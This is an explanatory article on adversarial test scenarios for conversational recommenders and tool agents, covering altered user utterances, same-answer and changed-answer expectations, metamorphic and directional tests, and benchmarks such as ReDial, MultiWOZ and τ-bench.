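# Adversarial test scenarios for conversational systems: altering what users say and comparing systems fairly

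## Conversational systems, stated preferences and altered utterances

An adversarial test scenario for a conversational system is a conversation that someone has designed or changed to find out where the system goes wrong. The tester may rewrite one sentence a user typed, or have a program play a user who is vague, short-tempered or dishonest. The system passes if it still does what the user's stated preferences call for, as far as the user is entitled to it. A stated preference is any want, dislike or constraint the user has expressed in the conversation. Researchers run such tests on systems that suggest films or change flight bookings, and use the results to compare them.

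*Evaluating the Robustness of Conversational Recommender Systems by Adversarial Examples* (Montazeralghaem and Allan, 2023) includes a conversation in which a user says that they like scary movies. The recommender asks whether they have watched *The Exorcist* (1973), and the user answers, "I have not seen the new one. I do like The Exorcist." The recorded reply suggests *The Last Exorcism* (2010), and the system under test picks the same film. When Montazeralghaem and Allan reversed the answer to "I have seen the new one. I do not like The Exorcist," the system picked *The Last Exorcism* again. Its first, correct suggestion was therefore poor evidence that it had used the user's answer at all.

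A milder edit exposed the opposite fault. They replaced "I do like The Exorcist" with "I enjoy watching the old one", which they considered the same preference, but the system now recommended *Old*, a 2021 film. The system seems to have matched the word "old" to the title, though one example isn't enough to confirm this.

Let C be the context, meaning everything in the conversation before the user's latest answer, A that answer, A' the altered answer, and S the system. The original output is R = S(C, A), and the output after the alteration is R' = S(C, A'). Because C stays fixed, a difference between R and R' must come from the answer, provided that S always gives the same output for the same input. If it doesn't, as may happen with a language model that samples its words, the tester has to run each version several times. Some edits should change the recommendation and others should not,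 so the tester has to decide which kind an edit is before looking at R'.

### Where the method comes from

Adversarial examples began in computer vision, where researchers found that adding noise too faint for a person to notice could change a model's output. Jia and Liang (2017) applied the idea to text in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Unlike faint noise in an image, a single changed word can alter the meaning of a paragraph, so they left the original text unchanged and appended a distracting sentence.

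Jia and Liang tested systems that read a paragraph from Wikipedia and answer a question by picking out a phrase. One paragraph included the fact that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and a "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had correctly named Elway as the 38-year-old changed its answer to Dean. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the right one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. The lower figure comes from choosing, for each model, the distracting sentence that lowered its score most. With a sentence chosen at random, all sixteen models still lost at least 20 points, while people lost 3.4.

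Jia and Liang required that a person agree the expected answer to an altered example is correct, and that the altered text stay close to the original. Both conditions also apply to dialogue. They also distinguished two weaknesses. Image models are over-sensitive, because their output changes when the meaning of the picture has not. The reading models were over-stable, because they treated a sentence as equivalent to another that merely shared its words. The same terms can describe the output in a dialogue test. The reversed answer about *The Exorcist* exposed over-stability, because the meaning changed but the recommendation did not, and the jump to *Old* exposed over-sensitivity.

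Work on dialogue followed within a few years. Montazeralghaem and Allan report that Cheng and colleagues had trained adversarial agents against a negotiation system by 2019. Montazeralghaem and Allan's own paper used altered utterances to test recommenders.

### Recommenders and tool agents

One of the two kinds of system that recur in this research is the conversational recommender, which helps people find and choose items "through natural-language dialogue" (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems*). Its output R is a ranked list of films, books or other items, and the tester looks at the first entry or the first few.

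Jannach (2022), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, describes the usual parts of such a system. One component turns the user's message into structured data, such as the films it names and what the user seems to want. A dialogue manager decides whether to ask another question or make a suggestion. A user model stores the preferences, a recommendation engine ranks the catalogue against them, and an output component words the reply. Some systems replace this chain with one model trained on recorded dialogues. Jannach points out that when a user gives up on a conversation, the cause may lie in any of the parts. Altering an utterance can likewise detect a fault without locating it. If the user reverses a preference and R' equals R, the language component may have missed the word "not", or the ranking engine may have given no weight to the stored dislike.

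A tool agent is a language model that talks with a user and acts for them by calling software functions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents in customer service for an online shop and an airline. The agent can look up an order, cancel it or exchange an item, and it must follow a policy document. Here R is the state of the database when the conversation ends. The tester compares what the agent wrote to the database with what it should have written, so the agent may phrase its messages however it likes and look up records in any order.

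### Regular, difficult and malicious users

A regular user wants something to which they are entitled and asks for it clearly enough. A difficult user has an equally legitimate goal but makes it hard for the system to meet. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) drew on marketing research and logs of real chats to identify four such behaviours: asking for services the agent cannot provide, wandering off the subject, losing patience, and sending incomplete messages. One of their examples of an incomplete message is "Book train, 2", from someone who wants to reserve a train for two people. A malicious user seeks something to which they are not entitled or tries to make the system fail.

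A user's manners are a poor guide to whether they are difficult or malicious. A customer who swears at the agent while demanding a refund that the shop owes them is difficult, while one who politely invents a story to get a refund they are not owed is malicious. Users are harder to classify when they ask for something the rules forbid because they do not know the rules. Yao and colleagues give the example of a passenger who wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy does not allow. The agent has to decline and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one, but the passenger is not malicious for asking.

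The type of user determines what counts as success. With a regular or difficult user, success includes providing whatever the user legitimately came for. With a malicious user who is after a particular benefit, the agent succeeds by withholding it. An agent that gave in to everybody could do well with honest users but would fail with every malicious one, and an agent that refused everybody would show the reverse, so a single score cannot represent performance with both groups.

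The word "adversarial" blurs the difference between malicious and ordinary users. Montazeralghaem and Allan introduce their tests partly as a defence against malicious users who feed a system modified input. But any honest film-goer might type "I do not like The Exorcist". The adversary in that case is the person who wrote the test, and the test measures how well the system serves ordinary users.

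### Four test beds

Much of the evidence comes from four collections of dialogues or tasks. *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations* (Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReDial, a collection of 10,006 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, one seeking a film and the other recommending. For every film mentioned, both workers recorded whether the seeker had seen it and whether the seeker liked it.

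*OpenDialKG* (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contains 15,673 role-played dialogues, 12,320 of them about recommending films or books. The workers who wrote them chose facts from a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) as they went, so each dialogue comes with links to the entries it mentions. Montazeralghaem and Allan, who used the same collection, give a total of 13,802 dialogues, so it is worth checking which version a score is based on.

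*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 written dialogues between people playing a tourist and a clerk. Each dialogue is built around a written goal, such as booking a four-star hotel and then a restaurant nearby. The original dataset had no software for an agent to make the bookings, so Shim and colleagues built that software and selected 89 tasks whose results they could check in a database.

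τ-bench was live from the start. It began with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each with a hidden instruction for a simulated user and one correct final state of the database. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor that adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user can call functions too, as a customer does when a technician talks them through resetting a phone. The collection is not clean. According to *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese counterpart, it still contains tasks that no agent could solve or that have no single correct outcome, even after revisions. A failure on one of those counts against the benchmark and not the agent.

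### What an ordinary score leaves out

A recommender can do well on ReDial in ways that have little to do with what the user wants. *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* (2026) reports that in 11.83% of test turns, a recommendation already appears earlier in the conversation. It cites earlier work that found a system could get competitive results by repeating films already mentioned.

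The labels that Li and colleagues collected point to a second weakness. Seekers said they liked 81% of the films mentioned and disliked 4.9%, and they did not say for the remaining 14%. A system could therefore ignore the word "not", assume the user liked every film named in the conversation, and seldom be wrong on this data. Altering A to express a dislike supplies cases that are rare in the recordings.

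Good results with cooperative users do not carry over to difficult ones. Shim and colleagues trained a small language model on successful bookings with a cooperative simulated user, and the model then completed 91.6% of the MultiWOZ tasks with users of that kind. When users wanted the same bookings but also asked for services the model could not provide, the rate dropped to 61.2%.

The ordinary score barely measures how a system handles malicious users. Budzianowski and colleagues generated the goals in MultiWOZ by randomly combining search requirements with bookings, and they kept only fully successful dialogues in the test set. A tourist in these dialogues may ask for a restaurant that does not exist, but has no reason to claim someone else's booking. An agent could therefore score perfectly without having to refuse an illegitimate request.

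### Replaying a dialogue or running a live one

One way to test a system on an altered utterance is to replay a dialogue. The tester takes a recorded conversation, cuts it off after the original utterance A, replaces A with the altered version A', and collects the system's output. Montazeralghaem and Allan tested three recommenders this way on ReDial and OpenDialKG. Replay takes little effort and gives every system the same text, which is about as close to a controlled experiment as dialogue testing gets.

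The drawback is that a human recommender asked the questions in C, so a system that would have asked a better question cannot ask it. The recording also stops fitting once the answer changes. In the reversed *Exorcist* example, the printed reply still tells the user to watch *The Last Exorcism*, although that reply was a response to A. Mahmud and colleagues relay a broader complaint from the literature that fixed evaluations of this sort do not reflect how users and recommenders respond to one another.

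In a live simulation, a second program called the user simulator writes the user's messages as the conversation proceeds. Yao and colleagues gave a language model a written instruction and had it talk to the agent until it signalled that it had finished. In one task the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent never sees this instruction and has to learn her preference by talking to her. The agent succeeds if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to the right card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still pass if it broke the shop's policy by processing the return without first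 asking her to confirm.

Here the tester alters utterances indirectly, by changing the instruction or the way the simulated user behaves. If the tester changed Mei Davis's instruction so that she preferred the exchange regardless of how much it saved her, the expected database would have to change too.

The tester gives up control over the text, because the simulator replies to whatever the agent has just written. Two agents with the same task soon receive different messages, and even one agent receives different wording on each run. Yao and colleagues used this variation to measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of a task. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about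 61% of the retail tasks in a single run but only about 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

Live simulation also introduces failures that the agent doesn't cause. If an instruction leaves out the payment method, the simulated user can pick a different card each time, so no single final database is correct. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each retail task more than 40 times and inspecting the tasks that an agent rarely or never solved. The simulator may also omit information the agent needs. Shim and colleagues therefore had a language model check every conversation for goal alignment, meaning whether the simulated user had conveyed all the intents and information the task required. They reran any conversation that failed this check.

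## Four scenario types and the answer each should produce

Montazeralghaem and Allan sort altered utterances into four scenario types. The tester either changes words in the user's answer or adds a sentence to it, and the edit either preserves the user's preference or reverses or cancels it. They expect S(C, A') = S(C, A) when the edit preserves the preference (a same-answer scenario) and S(C, A') ≠ S(C, A) when it doesn't (a changed-answer scenario).

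They illustrate all four with the conversation about *The Exorcist*, in which the system originally picked *The Last Exorcism*.

| Scenario | Edit to the user's answer | Expected pick | Actual pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, reworded | "I do like The Exorcist" becomes "I enjoy watching the old one" | *The Last Exorcism* | *Old* |
| Same answer, detail added | A sentence in favour of horror, then "I do not like action genre movies like The Fast and Furious" | *The Last Exorcism* | *The Fast and the Furious* |
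| Changed answer, reversed | The user has now seen the new one and does not like *The Exorcist* | Any other film | *The Last Exorcism* |
| Changed answer, contradiction added | "But I'm not in the mood to watch the new one" | Any other film | *The Last Exorcism* |

The system fails in every case, but Montazeralghaem and Allan chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often it fails. The two edits that add a sentence also test whether the system can handle a longer message.

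Comparing two outputs like this is a form of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for testing programs whose correct output is hard to state in advance. The tester specifies a relation that must hold between the outputs for two related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. The most common expectation was that the outputs would be equivalent, and the second most common was that they would differ. This method suits recommenders because the tester doesn't need to know the best film for a given user. But Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, point out that such a relation is only a necessary condition, so a system that violates it has a fault, but one that satisfies it may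 still be wrong.

### An earlier test on technical support

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) divided edits into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change" strategies, five years before the recommender study. Their main test bed was the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million two-person conversations from chat logs in which people get help with the Ubuntu operating system. The model reads a conversation and writes the next message. Niu and Bansal compared the technical verbs (activities, such as "install") and technical nouns (entities, such as "root") in the model's message with those in the message a person had actually sent, and computed an F1 score out of 100 for each.

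The five Should-Not-Change strategies were swapping neighbouring words, dropping common words such as "the", substituting paraphrases from a database, paraphrasing the text with a neural network, and introducing grammar errors. The Should-Change strategies negated the first verb in each utterance or replaced a word with its antonym, so that "install" became "uninstall". The models tested included VHRED, a neural network that generates replies.

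| Edit to the conversation | Activity F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.52 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10 | 3.42 |
| Common words dropped | 5.49 | 3.44 |
| Paraphrase from a database | 5.38 | 3.18 |
| Paraphrase by a neural network | 4.25 | 2.48 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60 | 3.09 |
| Negation | 6.06 | 3.42 |
| Antonym | 5.85 | 3.56 |

The neural paraphrases cut both scores by more than a quarter, which points to over-sensitivity. Part of that drop may have occurred because the paraphrases sometimes left information out. Human judges rated the paraphrases 3.26 out of 5.

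Negation made no statistically significant difference to either F1 score, which means the model failed the test. The F1 scores measure how closely the model's reply matches a message that someone wrote in response to the original conversation. Niu and Bansal put a "not" into every utterance, so that message should no longer have been a suitable reply. If the model had taken the "not" into account, its reply would have matched the message less closely and scored lower.

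The scores alone are weak evidence, because a score near 6 has little room to fall and an average can hide changes in individual replies. Niu and Bansal also measured how similar in meaning the replies were before and after each edit, on a scale where 1 means identical. VHRED's replies did change after negation (0.69), but they changed almost as much when neighbouring words were swapped, as in a typing slip (0.71), and far more after neural paraphrases (0.40). A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, showed the same order, with similarities of 0.81 after negation, 0.86 after swaps and 0.55 after paraphrase.

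Niu and Bansal then trained VHRED further on altered conversations. With Should-Not-Change edits they could simply present the original reply as the right one. With Should-Change edits the original reply was now the wrong one, so they added a penalty:

max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

Here t is the original reply, s the original conversation, a the altered conversation and M a margin, set to 0.1. The penalty is zero only if the model assigns t a sufficiently higher probability after s than after a. After this training, negation lowered the F1 scores to 5.01 and 3.12, as it should. Training on all the Should-Not-Change edits together also raised the scores on unaltered conversations, to 6.74 and 3.97.

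The same study found a more extreme case of over-stability in DynoNet, a model that plays a cooperative game with a copy of itself. Each copy has a private database, the two databases share exactly one entry, and the copies have to find it by talking. Either copy can also guess by selecting an entry, and the other sees the guess. They found the shared entry in 94% of normal games.

The edits that had worked on the Ubuntu models had no effect on DynoNet, so Niu and Bansal replaced every word in the messages at random. The copies of DynoNet still succeeded 82% of the time, because they could keep guessing and each guess revealed something. When Niu and Bansal kept the original entity names, such as those of schools and companies, and randomized only the other words, the copies succeeded 95% of the time. The model apparently used only the names in the messages. Misleading names cut the success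 rate to 77%, lower than with entirely random words.

### Why a test needs both halves

Suppose a recommender suggests *Titanic* to everybody. R' then equals R after any edit, so the recommender passes every same-answer test and fails every changed-answer test. Another recommender picks uniformly at random from a catalogue of N films. Two picks match with probability 1/N, so it passes a changed-answer test with probability 1 − 1/N, which is 99.99% for 10,000 films. Neither recommender uses what the user typed, but a tester who ran only same-answer tests or only changed-answer tests could rank one of them first.

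The same reasoning covers any recommender that ignores the user's latest answer. Its outputs R and R' are independent draws from the same distribution. If two draws match with probability q, the system passes same-answer tests at rate q and changed-answer tests at rate 1 − q. These rates add up to 1 for any q, provided the tester applies both kinds of edit to the same conversations. A total clearly above 1 is therefore evidence that the answer affects the output roughly as intended. A total below 1 means that harmless edits change the output more often than meaningful ones do.

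Something close to the constant recommender occurs in practice. *USB-Rec* (2025), which proposes a way to train language models as recommenders, describes a baseline model that kept suggesting its first films throughout a conversation despite the user's feedback. That model would have scored highly on a same-answer test. This is a single case, however, and the paper uses it to promote its own method.

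Training a system against only one kind of edit can make it more vulnerable to another. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Synonym substitutions fooled the language model BERT 36% of the time. Training against them cut this to 11%, but the success rate of antonym substitutions rose from 56% to 63%. For a related model, RoBERTa, it rose from 56% to 67%.

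Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had found the same trade-off in image models and offered an explanation. Robustness training teaches a model to keep its output for any input within a certain distance of the original, but distance is a poor measure of meaning. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and over-stable models still classified it as a 3. The problem is worse in language, where adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word.

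Training on both kinds of edit can reduce the trade-off. When Chen and colleagues did this with BERT, one version of their method lowered the success rate of antonym attacks from 57% under ordinary training to 34%, and that of synonym attacks from 37% to 26%, although the one-sided training did better against synonym attacks.

### Where the expected answer goes wrong

Unlike a handwritten digit, which has one correct label, a request for a film recommendation usually has many suitable answers. Let G(C, A) be the set of recommendations that would suit the user after answer A. The tester wants to know whether R' belongs to G(C, A'). Checking whether R' equals R is a substitute that can mislead.

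If the original recommendation was wrong, a system that repeats it after a harmless rewording still passes. Cho and colleagues ran their relations on data with known answers, and in about 27% of comparisons the relation held even though the original output was incorrect. A wrong original recommendation can also make a system fail a changed-answer test when its response is reasonable. If a system offers a romantic comedy to someone who loves horror, and the tester changes "love" to "hate", keeping the comedy is reasonable but counts as a failure. Tramèr and colleagues avoid both problems by starting only from inputs that the model classifies correctly. A tester of recommenders could do the same, but would have to discard conversations where the original recommendation was wrong.

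The added-detail scenario is difficult because "I do not like action genre movies" is a new preference, and a good recommender ought to use it. Montazeralghaem and Allan limited the problem by choosing a genre that the conversation had not mentioned and that differed from the correct film's genre. The correct film should therefore stay in first place, but any action films among the top ten ought to drop out. So it is fair to require the same first pick (if that pick was correct), but not the same ranking throughout. The system was still wrong to recommend *The Fast and the Furious*, which the user had just named as an example of what they didn't like.

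Reversal has a similar weakness. Someone who dislikes *The Exorcist* may still want another horror film, and the user here began by saying they like scary movies. If the system had first suggested *Halloween*, the reversed answer would have given it no reason to suggest a different film. The expectation does hold in the published example, but largely because the altered answer also says the user has seen "the new one", which is *The Last Exorcism* according to the recorded reply.

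The fourth scenario depends on what a pronoun refers to. Montazeralghaem and Allan's general recipe takes an answer such as "I do like the Exorcist" and adds "But I'm not in the mood to watch it". Here "it" refers to *The Exorcist*, so a system that was about to recommend *The Last Exorcism* could reasonably still do so. The version in the table avoids this problem because the user rules out "the new one". S(C, A') ≠ S(C, A) is a sound expectation only when the edit removes R from the set of suitable films.

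Even then, the different film may be unsuitable. If the user isn't in the mood for *The Last Exorcism*, a system could pass by recommending a cartoon for toddlers. Niu and Bansal accepted a similarly low standard. They recognised that an altered conversation might not call for any sensible action, and required only that the model respond differently, such as by saying it couldn't help.

Tests of tool agents can be stricter, because the tester usually knows the one correct final state of the database.

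### Saying which way the output should move

A directional expectation states which way the output should move after an edit, a requirement that falls between asking for a different answer and asking for an exact one. The term comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, whose invariance tests correspond to same-answer scenarios. To test directional expectations, Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and gave them to programs that rate how positive a text is. A program failed a test if its rating rose by more than 0.1. Google's commercial service failed 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase, and Microsoft's failed 0.8%.

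A program that gives every tweet the same rating would meet this expectation as worded, because its rating never rises. To detect over-stability, the tester has to require the rating to change in the right direction.

Recommenders suit this approach because catalogues usually list the genre of each film. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, built a recommender that works from a written profile of each user. They rewrote profiles to remove one concept, such as a genre, or to add one. They expected items with a removed concept to become less prominent, and items with an added concept to become more so. The same idea works for an altered utterance. Let h(R) be the share of horror films among the first ten recommendations. If the user goes from liking horror to disliking it, the tester can require

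h(R') ≤ h(R) − δ

where δ is the smallest fall that counts, for instance 0.2, or two films out of ten. The original list has to contain at least that many horror films, or the system cannot pass.

Directional expectations also resolve most of the hard cases above. When the user adds that they dislike action films, the share of action films must not rise and the horror films should stay. If the user turns against *The Exorcist*, that film and its close relatives should rank lower, while horror in general may stay where it is. When the user is not in the mood for *The Last Exorcism*, the system should replace it with another horror film. The random recommender passes the "different film" test nearly every time, but if a tenth of the catalogue is horror, it would pass a test that requires a different horror film only about one time in ten.

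The drawback is that testers must interpret each edit. They may disagree about whether "I do not like The Exorcist" is a comment on one film, on films about possession or on horror.

### What counts as the same answer

A language model can recommend the same film in many different sentences, so comparing its replies character by character would flag differences that no user would consider failures. For a recommender, the tester therefore extracts the film titles from each reply and compares those.

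Comparing lists requires a graded measure. Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both, and it is not affected by their order. Rank-biased overlap also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to agreement near the top. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) applies it to the top 20 apps that a model suggests.

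Replies without a list are harder to compare. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score the similarity of two texts, and set thresholds of 0.8 for "the same" and 0.4 for "different". When they checked 967 apparent failures by hand, across tasks with and without free-form answers, only 62% were real failures. Some false alarms arose because the comparison didn't recognise that two differently worded replies both said the answer was unknown.

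Zheng and colleagues note that a language model's output can also vary between runs of the same unaltered input, even when the software always selects the most probable next word, because of details of the implementation and hardware. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, twice. It named the same party both times in 85% of cases, although the overall distribution across parties was practically identical in the two runs. If a tester had made an edit between the runs that had no effect on the model, the model would have passed 85% of same-answer tests and 15% of changed-answer tests, which are the rates q and 1 − q from the argument above.

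Since such a system can't be held to strict equality, we can read S(C, A') = S(C, A) as requiring that outputs for A' agree with outputs for A about as often as outputs from repeated runs on A agree with one another.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, measured both quantities for OpenAI and Anthropic models that use web search to recommend business software and other products. When they repeated a prompt word for word, the sets of recommended brands had an average Jaccard similarity of between 0.50 and 0.61, depending on the model and its settings. When they reworded the prompt, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (customer relationship management software), the average fell to 0.288. The word-for-word baseline shows that much of the gap between 0.288 and 1, the score for identical sets, was ordinary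 variation rather than an effect of the rewording. The remaining drop is still large, though some of it may be legitimate because a few of the rewordings asked the model to compare products where the original asked for a recommendation.

They also added or changed constraints, for example by asking for a CRM for a start-up with fewer than 50 staff, and the similarity fell further, to 0.135. A change is desirable here, but the overlap figure can't show whether the new brands suited a small start-up.

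## Generating altered utterances and checking their meaning

Montazeralghaem and Allan wrote a rule for each of their four scenarios and had a program apply it to recorded answers. The rules use the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a Python library that can identify the nouns and verbs in a sentence and look up their synonyms and antonyms. The rules are simple enough to apply by hand. For example, a user might answer "I like watching horror movies" when the correct recommendation is *The Last Exorcism*.

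### Four rules, one sentence

To reword the answer, the program finds the verb and nouns and replaces them with the most similar synonyms it can find, keeping the verb's tense. "I like watching horror movies" becomes "I enjoy watching scary films". This reads well, but the steps don't guarantee a good result. A thesaurus may also list "revulsion" under "horror", and a program that chose the wrong sense would write "I enjoy watching revulsion films". A program that replaced nouns only with nouns would never find "scary", which is an adjective. Even "scary films" is slightly broader than "horror movies", since some scary films are thrillers. Niu and Bansal, who replaced words using a database of paraphrases, also had the difficulty that a paraphrase's validity depends on the context.

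Adding detail takes three steps. The program looks up the genre of the correct film in Wikipedia and DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. It then appends the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on that genre. Finally, it picks a different genre that the conversation hasn't mentioned, picks a random film from it, and appends a sentence saying that the user dislikes films of that kind. The published example doesn't quite follow this procedure. Its middle sentence, "The horror genre is a genre that has been growing on me overtime", expresses a preference, which an encyclopaedia's definition of horror would not do.

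The rule also requires the right answer as an input, and its output reveals part of that answer. A user who had never named a genre would bring up horror, which could make the recommender's task easier. If the program checks which genres a user has mentioned by searching for their names, it will miss any that the user has only implied, so someone who praised *Die Hard* without typing "action" would end up contradicting themselves.

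To reverse "I like watching horror movies", the program either replaces the verb with its antonym ("I hate watching horror movies") or negates it in the right tense ("I do not like watching horror movies"). The sentence has two verbs, and negating the second would produce "I like not watching horror movies". Negating the first verb, as Niu and Bansal did, works here but fails on "I saw *It* last year and loved it", because "I did not see *It* last year and loved it" makes no sense and leaves the preference unchanged. The rule also only adds "not", but in the reversed answer about *The Exorcist*, a person or program also removed one, changing "I have not seen the new one" to "I have seen the new one".

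To create the contradiction, the program appends the stock sentence "But I'm not in the mood to watch it". After "I like watching horror movies", "it" has nothing to refer to, because "horror movies" is plural. Changing "it" to "them" produces a sensible message from someone who likes horror but wants something else tonight. A safer template would name what the user is turning down, as in "But I'm not in the mood for a horror film tonight".

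Montazeralghaem and Allan chose synonyms over fuller paraphrases because they thought paraphrasing would need too much human labour. They report no human check of the sentences their rules produced, so nobody knows how many went wrong in these ways.

### How "the old one" led to *Old*

The edit that made a recommender suggest *Old* removed a film title as well as swapping in a synonym. The rewording rule should turn "I do like The Exorcist" into something like "I do enjoy The Exorcist", but the published version is "I enjoy watching the old one". The missing title may matter a good deal, because two of the three recommenders in the study draw on knowledge graphs, and "the old one" can't match an entry in such a graph as a film title can.

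The new phrase is also ambiguous. Earlier, the recommender asked about *It: Chapter One* (2017), and the user replied, "I have seen the old one", presumably meaning an earlier version of *It*. When the same words appear two turns later, they could refer to that film or to *The Exorcist*. *Old* is also not an absurd suggestion for someone who likes scary films, since it is a horror thriller.

The edit changed too much at once to show whether the word "old" caused the switch. A tester could try three smaller edits:

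- "I do enjoy The Exorcist" changes only the verb.
- "I do like that one" removes the title without using the word "old".
- "I do like that old film, The Exorcist" keeps the title and adds the word.

If the system switches to *Old* only after the last of these, the word is the likely cause.

### Editing the label before the sentence

All four rules change the words, and the tester has to infer the effect on the meaning. Two toolkits from 2020 reduce this guesswork by using labelled data. In the MultiWOZ bookings, annotators labelled each user message with slots and values, such as destination = Cambridge, so a program can track how an edit affects the label.

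Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, present a toolkit called LAUG, which alters messages in four ways:

- It inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces words at random but leaves the slot values alone. It can also replace a value, for instance changing Cambridge to Liverpool, and it then updates the label to match.
- It paraphrases. A language model writes a new message from the label, and the program restores any value the model has garbled and discards messages with missing or extra information.
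- It converts the message to speech and back to text, which introduces mishearings.
- It adds hesitations and self-corrections, such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge".

The results aren't always good English. The synonym step turned "I want to go to Cambridge" into "I wishing to go to Cambridge". Liu and colleagues had annotators inspect 1,000 messages of each kind, and the annotators judged 95.1% to 98.8% of the messages reasonable and 96.7% to 99.2% of the labels correct. The percentages don't all measure the same thing, because for mishearings the annotators judged whether the words sounded alike. "Free people" could therefore pass as a version of "for 3 people" even though it loses the party size.

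Liu and colleagues then tested models that turn a message into its label. One based on BERT scored an F1 of 93.4 on the original MultiWOZ messages, 91.0 after random word edits, 88.5 after paraphrase, 86.0 with hesitations and self-corrections, and 82.4 with mishearings. They also asked people to speak 240 requests in their own words and ran the recordings through a speech recogniser. The model scored only 65.2 on these transcripts, so the generated edits were much easier than real speech. Liu and colleagues attribute this to real messages combining several difficulties at once.

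*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) tests dialogue state trackers, the components that maintain a list of what the user has asked for so far. A program first drops, changes or adds items in the part of the user's goal that belongs to the current turn. A language model then writes a new user message based on the system's previous message and the altered goal.

The new message can omit something in the goal or add something that isn't in it. If the goal includes a table for two and the message omits the number, a filter that searches for each required value discards the message. If the message mentions a booking time that isn't in the goal, a classifier trained to recognise which slots a message mentions should reject it. The classifier had a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 93.5% on development data, so some errors get through. When the program only substitutes values, it doesn't change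 any value that also appears in the system's message, because the dialogue would be incoherent if the system offered British food and the user accepted Chinese food.

Three people checked 100 messages of each type. By majority vote, 96% to 99% of the messages written for altered goals expressed the goal exactly, compared with 85% of the original human messages. The originals did worse partly because that version of the dataset had annotation errors, which is a reason to check a recorded message's label before altering the message.

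The effect on the trackers was large. Li and colleagues counted a turn as correct only if the tracker's whole list was right, and by that measure one tracker, TRADE, fell from 49.4% to 18.6% on the hardest set. Paraphrases made by translating messages into German and back lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, though this slightly understates their effect because the test used the original message when no paraphrase passed the filter. The hardest set combined unusual requests with names of hotels and restaurants from outside the dataset. Substituting unfamiliar values from within MultiWOZ had already lowered accuracy by up to 11.8 points, and outside names lowered it by about 10 more, so unfamiliar names explain much of the drop.

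Someone testing a recommender could work in the same order, changing the record before writing the sentence. The record for "I like watching horror movies" is genre = horror, attitude = likes. If the tester changes the attitude to "dislikes" and then writes a sentence to fit, they know the intended meaning from the start, and no program has to work out which verb to negate.

### Leaving the rewriting to a language model

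Before today's chatbots existed, Niu and Bansal trained a neural network on five million pairs of paraphrases to reword dialogue, because swapping words one at a time can never turn "How old are you" into "What's your age". The network could also change the meaning in ways that are easy to overlook, as when it rewrote "It's not needed unless it is" as "It's not necessary until it is". Human judges gave the training pairs an average of only 3.54 out of 5.

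Current language models write more fluently, and testers now use them for most kinds of edit. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool agents, uses one to introduce typos and to rewrite users' requests and the descriptions of tools and their parameters. For each kind of edit, a second model, GPT-5.4, rated 50 pairs of original and edited text from 1 to 5 for whether they meant the same. Parameter descriptions were the hardest to rewrite without changing their meaning, because they are so short that one word can matter. The paper gives the example of "standard deviation" becoming "variance measure". Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that followed the new wording could compute the wrong number. GPT-5.4 nevertheless scored all 50 parameter pairs above 2, the score for a shift in intent.

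Fluency makes such errors harder to catch. A reader notices "I wishing to go" at once but may pass over "variance measure".

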